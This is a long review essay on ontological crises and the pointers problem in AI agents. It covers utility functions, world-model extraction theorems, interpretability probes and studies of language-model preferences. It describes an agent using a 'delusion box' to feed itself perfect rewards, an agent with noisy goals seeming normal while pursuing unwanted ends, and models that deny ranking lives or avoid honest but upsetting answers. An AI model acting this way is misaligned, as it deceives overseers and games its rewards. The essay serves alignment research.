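De Blanc's translation and the search for natural latents both start from a utility function defined over the states of a world model. Expected utility theory doesn't require this. An agent could instead score what it perceives or the propositions it believes. An ideal reasoner might never need to replace its ontology. Each of these alternatives avoids part of an ontological crisis but has a drawback.

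### Scoring what the agent perceives

AIXI avoids ontological crises because it assigns utility only to its history, which is the list of all its actions and observations so far. Each observation includes a reward, and the utility of a history is the latest reward.

Soares's example of an agent that puts a photograph in front of its own camera illustrates the problem informally. Ring and Orseau gave a more formal version, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) takes as its starting point. Their "delusion box" is a program that the agent can write as part of its action and that rewrites each observation before the agent receives it. Let the highest possible reward be 1, let r be the average reward the agent expects without the box, and let p be its probability that the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p. Leaving it alone gives at most rp + (1 −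 p), because the agent might do perfectly in a world that has no box. The agent will therefore choose the box once p is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is five-sixths if r is 0.8. By exploring, the agent can push p as close to 1 as it likes, and after that it feeds itself perfect rewards whatever happens outside.

Hibbard, a computer scientist, looked for a solution by examining his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight. He was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting and judged them reasonably happy. That judgement came from his model of the dogs rather than from seeing or hearing them, and he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

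His proposal has two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h, weighing how well each model fits against how plausible it was to begin with. It then computes utility from the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z stands for a possible history of those internal states, so the agent averages over everything that might be happening behind its observations.

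In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on-off variables that mostly follow a fixed cycle, with a random slip on 1% of time steps. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own sensor readings, but then it would miss the slips and guess less accurately, so Hibbard proves that it leaves the sensors alone. The proof relies on the randomness, because in a fully predictable environment an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its sensors and would have no reason to keep them accurate. Hibbard acknowledges that he has worked examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents.

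The proposal's drawback is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned the variables the function refers to. In the example, they write "the environment variable that is not observed" and trust that the learned model will contain exactly one match, but it might contain none or several. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in a model that nobody has seen yet. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this exist and leaves out the details, which amounts to assuming a solution to the pointers problem.

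The ontological crisis also recurs here. Hibbard expects a real agent to keep learning, and notes that the match between the specification and the model may change or fail altogether as it does. He also shows that, under some usual assumptions, an agent will not choose to modify its own utility function. But that result covers only the specification, so if the phrase "John Smith's health" came to match a different variable, the agent's goal would change even though nobody had edited the specification.

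Theorists moved to learned models anyway, because scoring percepts also requires assumptions about the environment. Hibbard points out that a designer who relies on a reward signal must already know that the signal accurately reflects what the agent should be doing, which is substantial knowledge about the environment. A percept-based agent always knows what its utility function refers to, but the function refers to percepts, which are the wrong thing.

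### Desirability without complete worlds

Leonard Savage's decision theory, a standard framework since 1954, distinguishes states of the world, consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. The agent has to rank every such assignment, including absurd ones. The 2025 essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

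In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a framework in which acts, states and consequences are all propositions. If the agent can consider A and B, it can also consider "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Every proposition that it thinks possible has a probability P and a desirability U, which is roughly how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. For two propositions that cannot both be true, the desirabilities must satisfy an averaging formula:

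U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose Ana thinks her father will have at most one visitor on Sunday. An old friend may come, with probability 0.3 and desirability 8, or a cousin, with probability 0.1 and desirability 4. The desirability of "he has a visitor" is then (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4 = 7, which is closer to the friend's value because the friend is more likely to come. Ana can work this out without describing a complete state of the universe.

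In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses this framework to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function is a computable function that assigns each world a number. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must therefore detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. Demski would rather start from the agent, which infers both tables and quarks from experience, so neither has to be defined in terms of the other. There need not be any complete worlds, since the agent might always be able to add more detail to a description.

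He illustrates the computability problem with a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if the agent never does. No program can calculate the utility of a world in which nobody presses the button, because it would have to check infinitely many days. An agent with probabilities only has to update its expected utility as days pass, without ever evaluating an endless world. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to never pressing the button, 0.25 to pressing it on the first day, 0.125 to pressing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0, then falls to about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two.

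A reviewer of Demski's post doubts that this works in general. If a randomly chosen program presses the button when it halts, the process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is uncomputable. The reviewer also asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Demski later acknowledged that he had included the computability requirement in the view he was attacking so that he could make several points at once. Of those points, only the one about complete worlds matters for ontological crises.

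An agent that values propositions avoids one part of the ontological crisis. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent needed atoms to define its goal, but a Jeffrey–Bolker agent can value "this room is at 20 degrees" directly. When it revises its beliefs about what matter consists of, it keeps that proposition and values it as much as before.

To act on that value, though, the agent has to connect the proposition to its new physics. If s is a state described in the new terms, and the propositions r are the possible temperatures, the averaging formula gives

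U(s) = Σᵣ P(r | s) · U(r and s)

If the agent cares only about temperature, U(r and s) equals U(r), and the result is de Blanc's translation formula with P(r | s) in place of his map φ. The axioms allow any coherent set of these probabilities, including one that links "20 degrees" to the wrong physical states, which raises the question of reference again. It also isn't clear what such a probability would mean where there is no fact to be uncertain about, as with the middle square of de Blanc's corridor.

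New distinctions also require new values. Suppose Ana realises that the friend might stay for lunch or just drop by, and thinks the two equally likely. Their desirabilities must average 8, but they could be 10 and 6 or 14 and 2. The constraint is even weaker for rare cases. Carbon-14 makes up so little of the world's carbon that a diamond maximiser could give it almost any value without noticeably changing the average for carbon.

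The framework handles the ghost example particularly badly. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage that the agent never has to evaluate anything it considers impossible. But when the believers in ancestral ghosts become certain that there are none, the framework excludes the proposition "the ghosts are happy" and no longer gives it a desirability, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Something these people cared about has become undefined, which is an ontological crisis in the original sense.

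Demski's reviewer reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. The reviewer agrees that it is a mistake to define utility over whatever physicists currently consider fundamental, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how observations change their desirability. Demski hopes to get this from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should revise its expectations. The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps the utility function and changes how the agent takes expectations, but has restrictions of its own. It is therefore still unclear whether utility functions are the part that needs replacing.

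### An agent that never changes its ontology

An agent that fails to carry its goal into a new ontology may still function. It will probably still understand the world, since its own successful reasoning led it to the new ontology. Its utility function may be so scrambled that none of its actions affect its utility. The agent might then do nothing, gather resources in case some remote possibility turns out to matter, or come under the control of a subsystem built for a minor job such as managing memory. If its actions do affect its utility under the scrambled function, the agent will pursue some alien goal, perhaps one strange enough for people to notice.

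The worst outcome is probably a new utility function that looks like the old one with a lot of noise added. The agent would seem normal for a long time while working towards something nobody wanted. A little noise is also dangerous, though some of the safeguards the agent's designers built into the utility function might survive.

All of this assumes that the agent drops one ontology and adopts another, which an ideal Bayesian reasoner never does. It starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis it can consider, and evidence only shifts probability among those hypotheses. If its designers wrote the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, the utility function applies to every hypothesis the agent will ever hold. If the agent sees evidence of quantum physics, it will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, build a model of the quantum phenomena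 out of objects in its original ontology.

This reply is correct, so an ontological crisis in the strict sense requires a departure from ideal Bayesian reasoning. But Arbital's diamond maximiser, restricted to classical atoms, is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and it ended up trying to make diamonds outside an imaginary simulation. Its utility function stayed well defined but lost all connection with what its programmers meant. Such an agent avoids the ontological crisis but still has the pointers problem, which is harder to detect because the agent is never unsure what it wants.

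A broader prior would not obviously help. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, so no discovery could fall outside it. But its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, so designers could define a goal only in terms of the agent's actions and observations, and such a goal is again vulnerable to the delusion box.

Real agents cannot start with every hypothesis. People come up with ideas they had never assigned any probability to, and so would any AI with finite memory. Economists and philosophers call this growing awareness, and they have worked out in some detail how it should change an agent's beliefs.

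### Preferences over things nobody had thought of

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) observes that a Bayesian's universe only shrinks, as evidence rules possibilities out, and develops a theory in which it can also grow. The agent knows of some acts and consequences, and a state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

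Their main result is that when an agent becomes aware of new states, the ratios between the probabilities of the old states stay the same. If three states had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a newly conceived state takes 0.2, the old ones shrink to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The new utility function also extends the old one, so every old consequence keeps its utility. This follows from an axiom that the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences does not change as its awareness grows.

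That axiom assumes most of what an agent in an ontological crisis needs, which is that the old consequences all still exist in the new model, described as before. Karni and Vierø's example from physics meets this condition. Under Newton's theory, light from a moving torch should travel faster than light from a stationary one. When the agent discovers that it doesn't, a state it had ruled out becomes possible, but the consequence, light reaching a target at 186,300 miles per second, still means the same thing. The axiom doesn't determine how to value the new consequences when an old one splits into several, as "more diamond" does once the new model contains two kinds of carbon.

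The result also doesn't determine the utility of the new consequence or the probability of the new states. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. In both cases the theorist infers these quantities from the agent's preferences. That is reasonable for an economist studying people who already have preferences. But an agent in an ontological crisis lacks preferences over the new outcomes, and the theory assumes that its agents can rank every act, including those with newly discovered consequences.

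Even the rule for beliefs is disputed. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, defends a version of it as a kind of conservatism: an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities should preserve the relations among its old attitudes. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, quote Bradley's argument and reject the rule as a general requirement. They distinguish expansion, where the agent thinks of a possibility outside all its old ones, from refinement, where it divides an old possibility more finely. Before Einstein, physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, but they had never considered special relativity. When they did consider it, they rightly changed their relative confidence in the old claims about light. A weaker rule, which preserves only the probabilities conditional on Newton's theory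 being true, works for relativity, but Steele and Stefánsson show that it fails for refinement.

One of their counterexamples, taken from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, is close to an ontological crisis. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of one half each. Then it occurs to you that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should stay equally likely, so "lion" should become less likely than heads, because it is now only one of the ways to get tails. The rule would require heads to stay as likely as both tails and "lion", which is possible only if Stonehenge has a probability of zero.

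What happens to the belief in this example can also happen to a goal. Someone who had wanted the coin to land on "tails, the lion side" would have to decide whether they had cared about tails or the lion. De Blanc's corridor agent faced a similar choice about its second square.

Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given and do not try to settle such cases. They do explain how an agent can allow for surprises in advance, by adding a catch-all proposition to its list of possibilities, something like "an outcome I haven't thought of". Their example is a policymaker deciding whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. Suppose cooling is 10 units better than doing nothing in every outcome she can describe, but she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and expects cooling to be 200 units worse than doing nothing in that case. The expected difference is 0.9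 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so she should refrain. She can base her estimate for the catch-all on experience, such as how bad the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were.

Karni and Vierø (2016) also assign utilities to consequences that the agent cannot yet imagine and that may not exist. As Steele and Stefánsson read them, Karni and Vierø take such a utility to reflect how much the agent likes being surprised in general. Either way, the agent values the prospect of discovering something without thereby ranking the particular things it might discover.

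*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent with a causal model, which makes its agent the closest of these to Wentworth's. In one example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting this to raise his utility from −2 to −1. Instead, people breed cobras to collect the bounty, some snakes escape, and his utility falls to −5. His model gave this outcome a probability of zero, so he cannot use Bayes' rule to update on it. The paper therefore gives him a back-up set of beliefs for evidence that his current model cannot explain, and he switches to a model that includes the breeding.

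The governor never has an ontological crisis, however radically he revises his beliefs, because the full list of variables is fixed from the start, even if he ignores some of them. One of these variables is his utility. Halpern and colleagues add that it is reasonable, though not necessary, to assume that he always observes it. That would make it much like AIXI's reward and very unlike Wentworth's plaque, whose loss Wentworth would never have discovered.

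They also describe an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete. It gives each action a probability of producing a surprise, and assigns a single value, v*, to a paradigm shift that would make it abandon its current beliefs. This value helps it decide whether to look for surprises. But v* has to be the same whether the agent discovers that people are breeding cobras or that atoms don't exist. After the shift, v* also doesn't help the agent choose between two outcomes that it couldn't describe before.

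## Do agents trained without a world model contain one anyway?

Every agent discussed so far has had a world model that its designers or a theorist could point to. Many agents are trained without one. Engineers call an agent model-free if training adjusts only what it does, or how highly it rates each action, without teaching it to predict what its environment will do next. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

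### Reading probabilities from choices

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state. When it takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a probability that depends only on s, a and s′. The agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

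A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. One sequence might be to reach the kitchen at some point and then switch on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

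The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, and each push gets it through with an unknown probability. The robot has to push the door ten times, coming back after each attempt. To meet its goal, it must either turn left as its first move and then get through at most k times, or turn right and then get through more than k times. Nothing it does later can improve its odds, so the first turn shows which result it treats as more likely.

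If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of getting through at most twice is 38%, and at most three times is 65%. The best possible robot therefore turns right when k is 0, 1 or 2 and left from k = 3 onwards. An observer who raises k one step at a time sees the switch at 3 and estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because turning left at k = 2 would give it a 38% chance when turning right would give it 62%. A robot with a δ of 0.4 could switch at 2, and the estimate would then be 0.2.

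Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment. The error P̂ − P in each estimate has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The opening move takes one sub-goal and each attempt takes two, so goals of depth n allow (n − 1)/2 attempts. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the limit on the estimate's error is about 0.24 at n = 11, which allows five attempts. The estimate could then be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74, which is too imprecise to be much of a model. At n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, the limit falls to about 0.07.

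The agent can still miss rare events. With the same δ and n = 101, the error limit for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could behave as though the transition never happens.

### How much competence the theorem needs

The result requires the agent to succeed at multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal without its policy implying any bound on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to reach a target state. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 0.01 or 0.99. In less extreme environments, the agent's choices would show which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely.

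An agent's policy can also be optimal for a single long-run reward while carrying little information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who starts with a uniform prior over all environments with N states and m actions, then learns which policy is optimal. There are mᴺ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so the observer gains exactly N log₂ m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

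The theorem's bound suggests that the error can shrink towards zero as goals get deeper, provided the failure rate δ stays below 1. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and looks only at the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to make the agent exceed it. The theorem can therefore apply to these agents only up to a limited depth.

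The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Allowing randomness weakens the guarantee. With 50 attempts, the limit in the example above rises from 0.07 to about 0.12. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that decided every either-or goal by coin toss would do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

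Oddly, under partial observability, an agent with a low failure rate must still know the transition probabilities, even if all states look identical to it. The robot with the door could wander at random until it had made its ten pushes, since the goals have no time limit. It would never know where it was or whether it had succeeded. It needs skill only in the first turn, where it has to know how likely the door is to open.

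Cifuentes traces this to how the goals are phrased: they refer to the true states of the environment, as Wentworth's wish about his plaque does. If they referred to observations instead, as AIXI's goals do, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. In this version of the theorem, the agent's knowledge therefore depends on someone having scored it on states it could not see. That is possible in a simulator but much harder when the state is someone's loneliness.

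In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent needs to bet well, on average, on its own future observations. It needs enough memory to tell apart any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. It doesn't need to represent the hidden states behind the observations, since different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. A system that had to predict Sunday phone calls from Ana's father would have to remember whatever in past calls helped predict the next one, but it wouldn't need a variable for his loneliness.

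Nayebi does find one condition under which a translation between two agents must exist. If both bet almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers distinctions that the tests don't require, their memories are the same except for their labels. This resembles the guarantee for natural latents, but here the choice of tests determines which concepts carry over. Few trained systems are likely to have memories limited in this way.

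### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth 600. For the least experienced agents, goals of depth 600 only reduced the error to 0.155, presumably because the procedure was by then accurately recovering the agents' own mistaken beliefs.

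The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But each agent built a model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can use an agent's choices alone to recover a model from an agent designed to build one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, ran the missing test on agents trained without a world model. These agents learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking an action in a given state while pursuing a given goal. The Bellman equation, a basic formula of reinforcement learning, sets an action's Q-value equal to the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Training normally uses experience of the environment to find the Q-values, but Letcher and colleagues instead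 start from the Q-values and solve for the probabilities.

Suppose that pulling a lever takes the agent either to the kitchen, which it values at 1, or to the garden, which it values at 0.2, and that its Q-value for pulling the lever is 0.76. If p is the probability of ending up in the kitchen, then p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.76, so p is 0.7. More possible destinations mean more unknowns, but each additional goal supplies another equation. One goal can be enough if the environment is deterministic, but if chance plays a part, guaranteeing a unique answer generally requires at least as many goals as there are states.

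The method worked well in simple simulated worlds. In FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms, one goal was enough to recover the environment almost perfectly when moves were deterministic, and 20 goals were enough when the grid could teleport the agent. In Reacher, where the agent moves a jointed arm to target positions, Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from an agent trained on only four such goals, then trained new policies entirely inside that model. The new policies were nearly optimal at making the arm turn at particular speeds, although none of the original agent's goals involved speed. Agents that performed better also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and model accuracy.

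This is good evidence that model-free training can teach an agent a lot about how its world works, including things its rewards didn't specify. It also shows that an agent may "contain" a world model only in the weak sense that someone could derive one from what it stores. In the lever example, the agent stores the numbers 1, 0.2 and 0.76, and somebody has to solve the equation to get 0.7.

### Extractable and separate models

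The theorem applies to any policy that makes the right choices, even a lookup table with one entry for each combination of goal and history. An observer could work out the door's probability from the table, but no part of the table would be a model of the door. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, and leave open whether the agent plans with it. An extractable world model is one that an observer can compute from an agent's choices or values. The pointers problem and ontological crises assume a separate world model, which is a part of the agent with variables that someone could find and that other parts could take as inputs.

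No real network has room for a table covering more than a tiny fraction of possible goals, so a capable network probably reuses what it knows across goals. It therefore likely has some shared store of knowledge, but that store need not be separate from whatever chooses the actions. Engineers do build some agents with a separate learned world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes other recent designs that use one joint probability distribution to predict both what will happen and what to do, and the same network may make both predictions. If the world model and the policy share most of their weights, it may be impossible to remove the world model without breaking the policy.

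The extracted model also describes the world in the observer's terms, because the observer chooses the state, action and outcome in each query. To use the procedure on Arbital's diamond maximiser, the programmers would have to give it goals about carbon atoms, and it would already have to understand those goals as they did. But their original problem was that they couldn't refer to carbon atoms inside its model.

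The extracted model also isn't the causal graph in Wentworth's account. It gives the probability of the next complete state, which in general doesn't determine how variables affect one another within a single moment. Almost any set of transition probabilities would fit both a world in which loneliness makes Ana's father tired and one in which tiredness makes him lonely. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents must have this sort of causal knowledge, but it applies only to agents that can adapt when the environment itself changes.

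The goals in the theorem also come from outside. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer a goal. The new procedure uses a policy and a set of goals to infer a world model. If an AI has acquired goals that nobody wrote down, an observer who knows only its behaviour has the policy but neither the goals nor the world model, so a surprising action could come from an unusual goal or a false belief.

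Lu and colleagues prove something similar even when the goals are known. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. An observer who assumed the agent was competent would then extract this false model.

### Evidence from inside networks

Researchers can also look inside a network instead of querying it. The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a small language-model-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, and these successfully identified what was on each square. When the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different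 position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using the board information to make its predictions.

The simplest probes had done poorly at telling black squares from white ones. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), showed that they worked well when trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network did represent the board, but using different concepts from the ones researchers had first tested for. Someone could guess the right concept for a board with 64 squares and two colours, but guessing the right one for human happiness would be much harder.

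Probing has its own weaknesses. Richens and colleagues point out that it needs a list of states to look for, and that when people train a probe with labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both. They also distinguish a representation of the current state from a model of how states change, which planning requires. Other researchers have since reported signs of planning inside game-playing networks.

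*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) proposes tests of whether a sequence model has learned the structure behind its data. A model that has should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and at least some different continuations after two that lead to different states. Networks trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan nearly always suggested legal turns but did badly on these tests. A street map reconstructed from their outputs included streets that do not exist, and their navigation got worse when they had to take detours. For Othello, a network trained on randomly generated games did much better than one trained on championship games, which cover a narrower range of positions.

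In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. They concluded that it had learned shortcuts specific to its task.

These failures don't contradict the theorem. Suggesting a legal next turn is close to the one-step case, in which an agent need not reveal any transition probabilities. A network that gets lost on a detour doesn't have a low failure rate for deep goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. By contrast, the Reacher agent learned enough from four goals about position to support goals about speed. Whether a system learns underlying structure or shortcuts seems to depend heavily on how varied its training tasks are and how far ahead they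 require it to look.

A single system can have both. Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. They tried this on an agent that planned its way through a maze with 625 positions, using a patchy model built from limited experience. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true probability of the transition, or a good estimate of it, so people can use it to audit an agent in a simulator but not to find out whether an agent is right about something they don't understand themselves.

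### What remains of the first assumption

Unlike the explicit agent, a trained agent may not have a world model as a separate part. But if it succeeds at many multi-step goals, it must have accurate information about the parts of the world its success depends on. So nobody can avoid the pointers problem by building a highly capable general agent that knows nothing about how the world works. The problem may even be harder for a trained agent, because before researchers can ask which of the network's variables corresponds to a father's loneliness, they have to establish that it has such variables. Othello-GPT shows that even a simple network may organise its knowledge in a way that researchers do not expect.

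The picture of an ontological crisis changes more. De Blanc's agent replaces one complete model with another and can compare the two. A network with patchy knowledge could revise only part of it during training, and the old model would be lost unless engineers had saved the earlier weights. Extracting a world model before and after the revision might not reveal the change, because the procedure expresses both models in the observer's terms, and a network could reorganise its concepts completely and still give the same answers about doors and levers.

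## Do trained networks contain anything like a utility function?

An explicit agent has both a world model and a utility function. The theorem about world models takes the agent's goals as given, so it doesn't help us find a utility function. A statement about what a network values may make any of three claims. The first is that the network's choices fit a utility function, meaning that a single ranking of outcomes predicts them. The second is that some internal state encodes this ranking, so an observer could read it from the network's activity. The third is that this state causes the choices, so changing the state would change them.

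Each claim can be true without the next. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. A function that describes a system's choices is called an as-if utility function, whether or not anything inside the system stores it. A state can also carry information without causing anything, just as a car's fuel gauge shows how far you can drive but moving the needle doesn't change that distance.

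De Blanc's ontological crisis requires all three. His agent gets stuck because it consults its utility function before acting, and the function's inputs are gone. If a utility function only describes an agent from outside, losing its inputs is a problem for the person describing the agent.

### Separate desires or useful descriptions

Philosophers argued about this when neural networks were tiny. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology*, pointed out that people treat beliefs and desires as separate items in everyday explanations. Each has a particular content, can be gained or lost on its own, and causes particular actions. In one of their examples, a woman has two reasons to go to her office, to read her email and to talk to her research assistant. It makes sense to suppose that she went today only because of the email, but this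 requires the two desires to be separate enough for one to cause the trip without the other.

They then trained a network with four hidden units to classify 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The same few units and weights helped produce every answer, so no single part of the network stored the fact about dogs. They trained another network on the same sentences plus one more. Its weights differed throughout, and no part of it corresponded to the extra fact. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs or desires in the everyday sense.

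Interpretationists, philosophers in the tradition of Daniel Dennett, reply that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do. The beliefs and desires don't have to be separate items in its head. Dennett gave the example of a chess program whose behaviour was criticised by the designer of a rival program, who said that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark would help an opponent, although no line of the program contained such a rule.

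For an interpretationist, then, a network whose choices fit a utility function well enough has desires, whatever happens inside it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would also require a separate internal state that causes the choices. This dispute is partly about the word "desire", but part of it matters to engineers. They could inspect and edit a state that causes behaviour, but they can safely rely on a pattern in behaviour only in circumstances like those where it was observed. The internal state could be spread across thousands of units and still count as separate, provided researchers can change that pattern of activity without changing the rest.

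### Choices between pairs of outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models' choices fit a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because the order of the options can affect the answer.

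A model may choose the parrot 16 times out of 20, so the researchers needed a utility function that allows for inconsistency. They gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x has a mean of 0.9, y has a mean of 0.3 and both have a standard deviation of 0.6, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 76% of the time.

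The researchers fitted these numbers to the choices in some of the pairs and used them to predict the choices in others. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The numbers fitted the choices of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. More capable models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked directly, some models denied ranking human lives, but their choices traded lives in different countries at unequal rates.

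A model that answers "A" does not have to act on its choice, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they chose. Models avoided the longer version of a tedious job, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than the longer version of a creative one. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. Some preferences, such as a dislike of real-estate tasks, have no obvious source in training.

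Philosophers have long objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test based on this objection. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make a seven-rung ladder. A ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one against any alternative.

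Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these comparisons rose from bottom to top without a reversal. The best configuration reached 80.1%. The models understood the ladders, since they picked the better of two rungs 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. The reversals against outside alternatives therefore contradicted the models' own ranking. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%, although letting the models reason before answering improved both scores.

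This test is strict, because a fall from 50% to 48% on one rung fails the whole ladder. A curve with no reversals still fitted the choices closely, with an average R² of 0.93. The result seems compatible with the finding that cycles become rarer in more capable models. Both studies suggest that models have a rough ranking of very different outcomes but are inconsistent when the differences are small.

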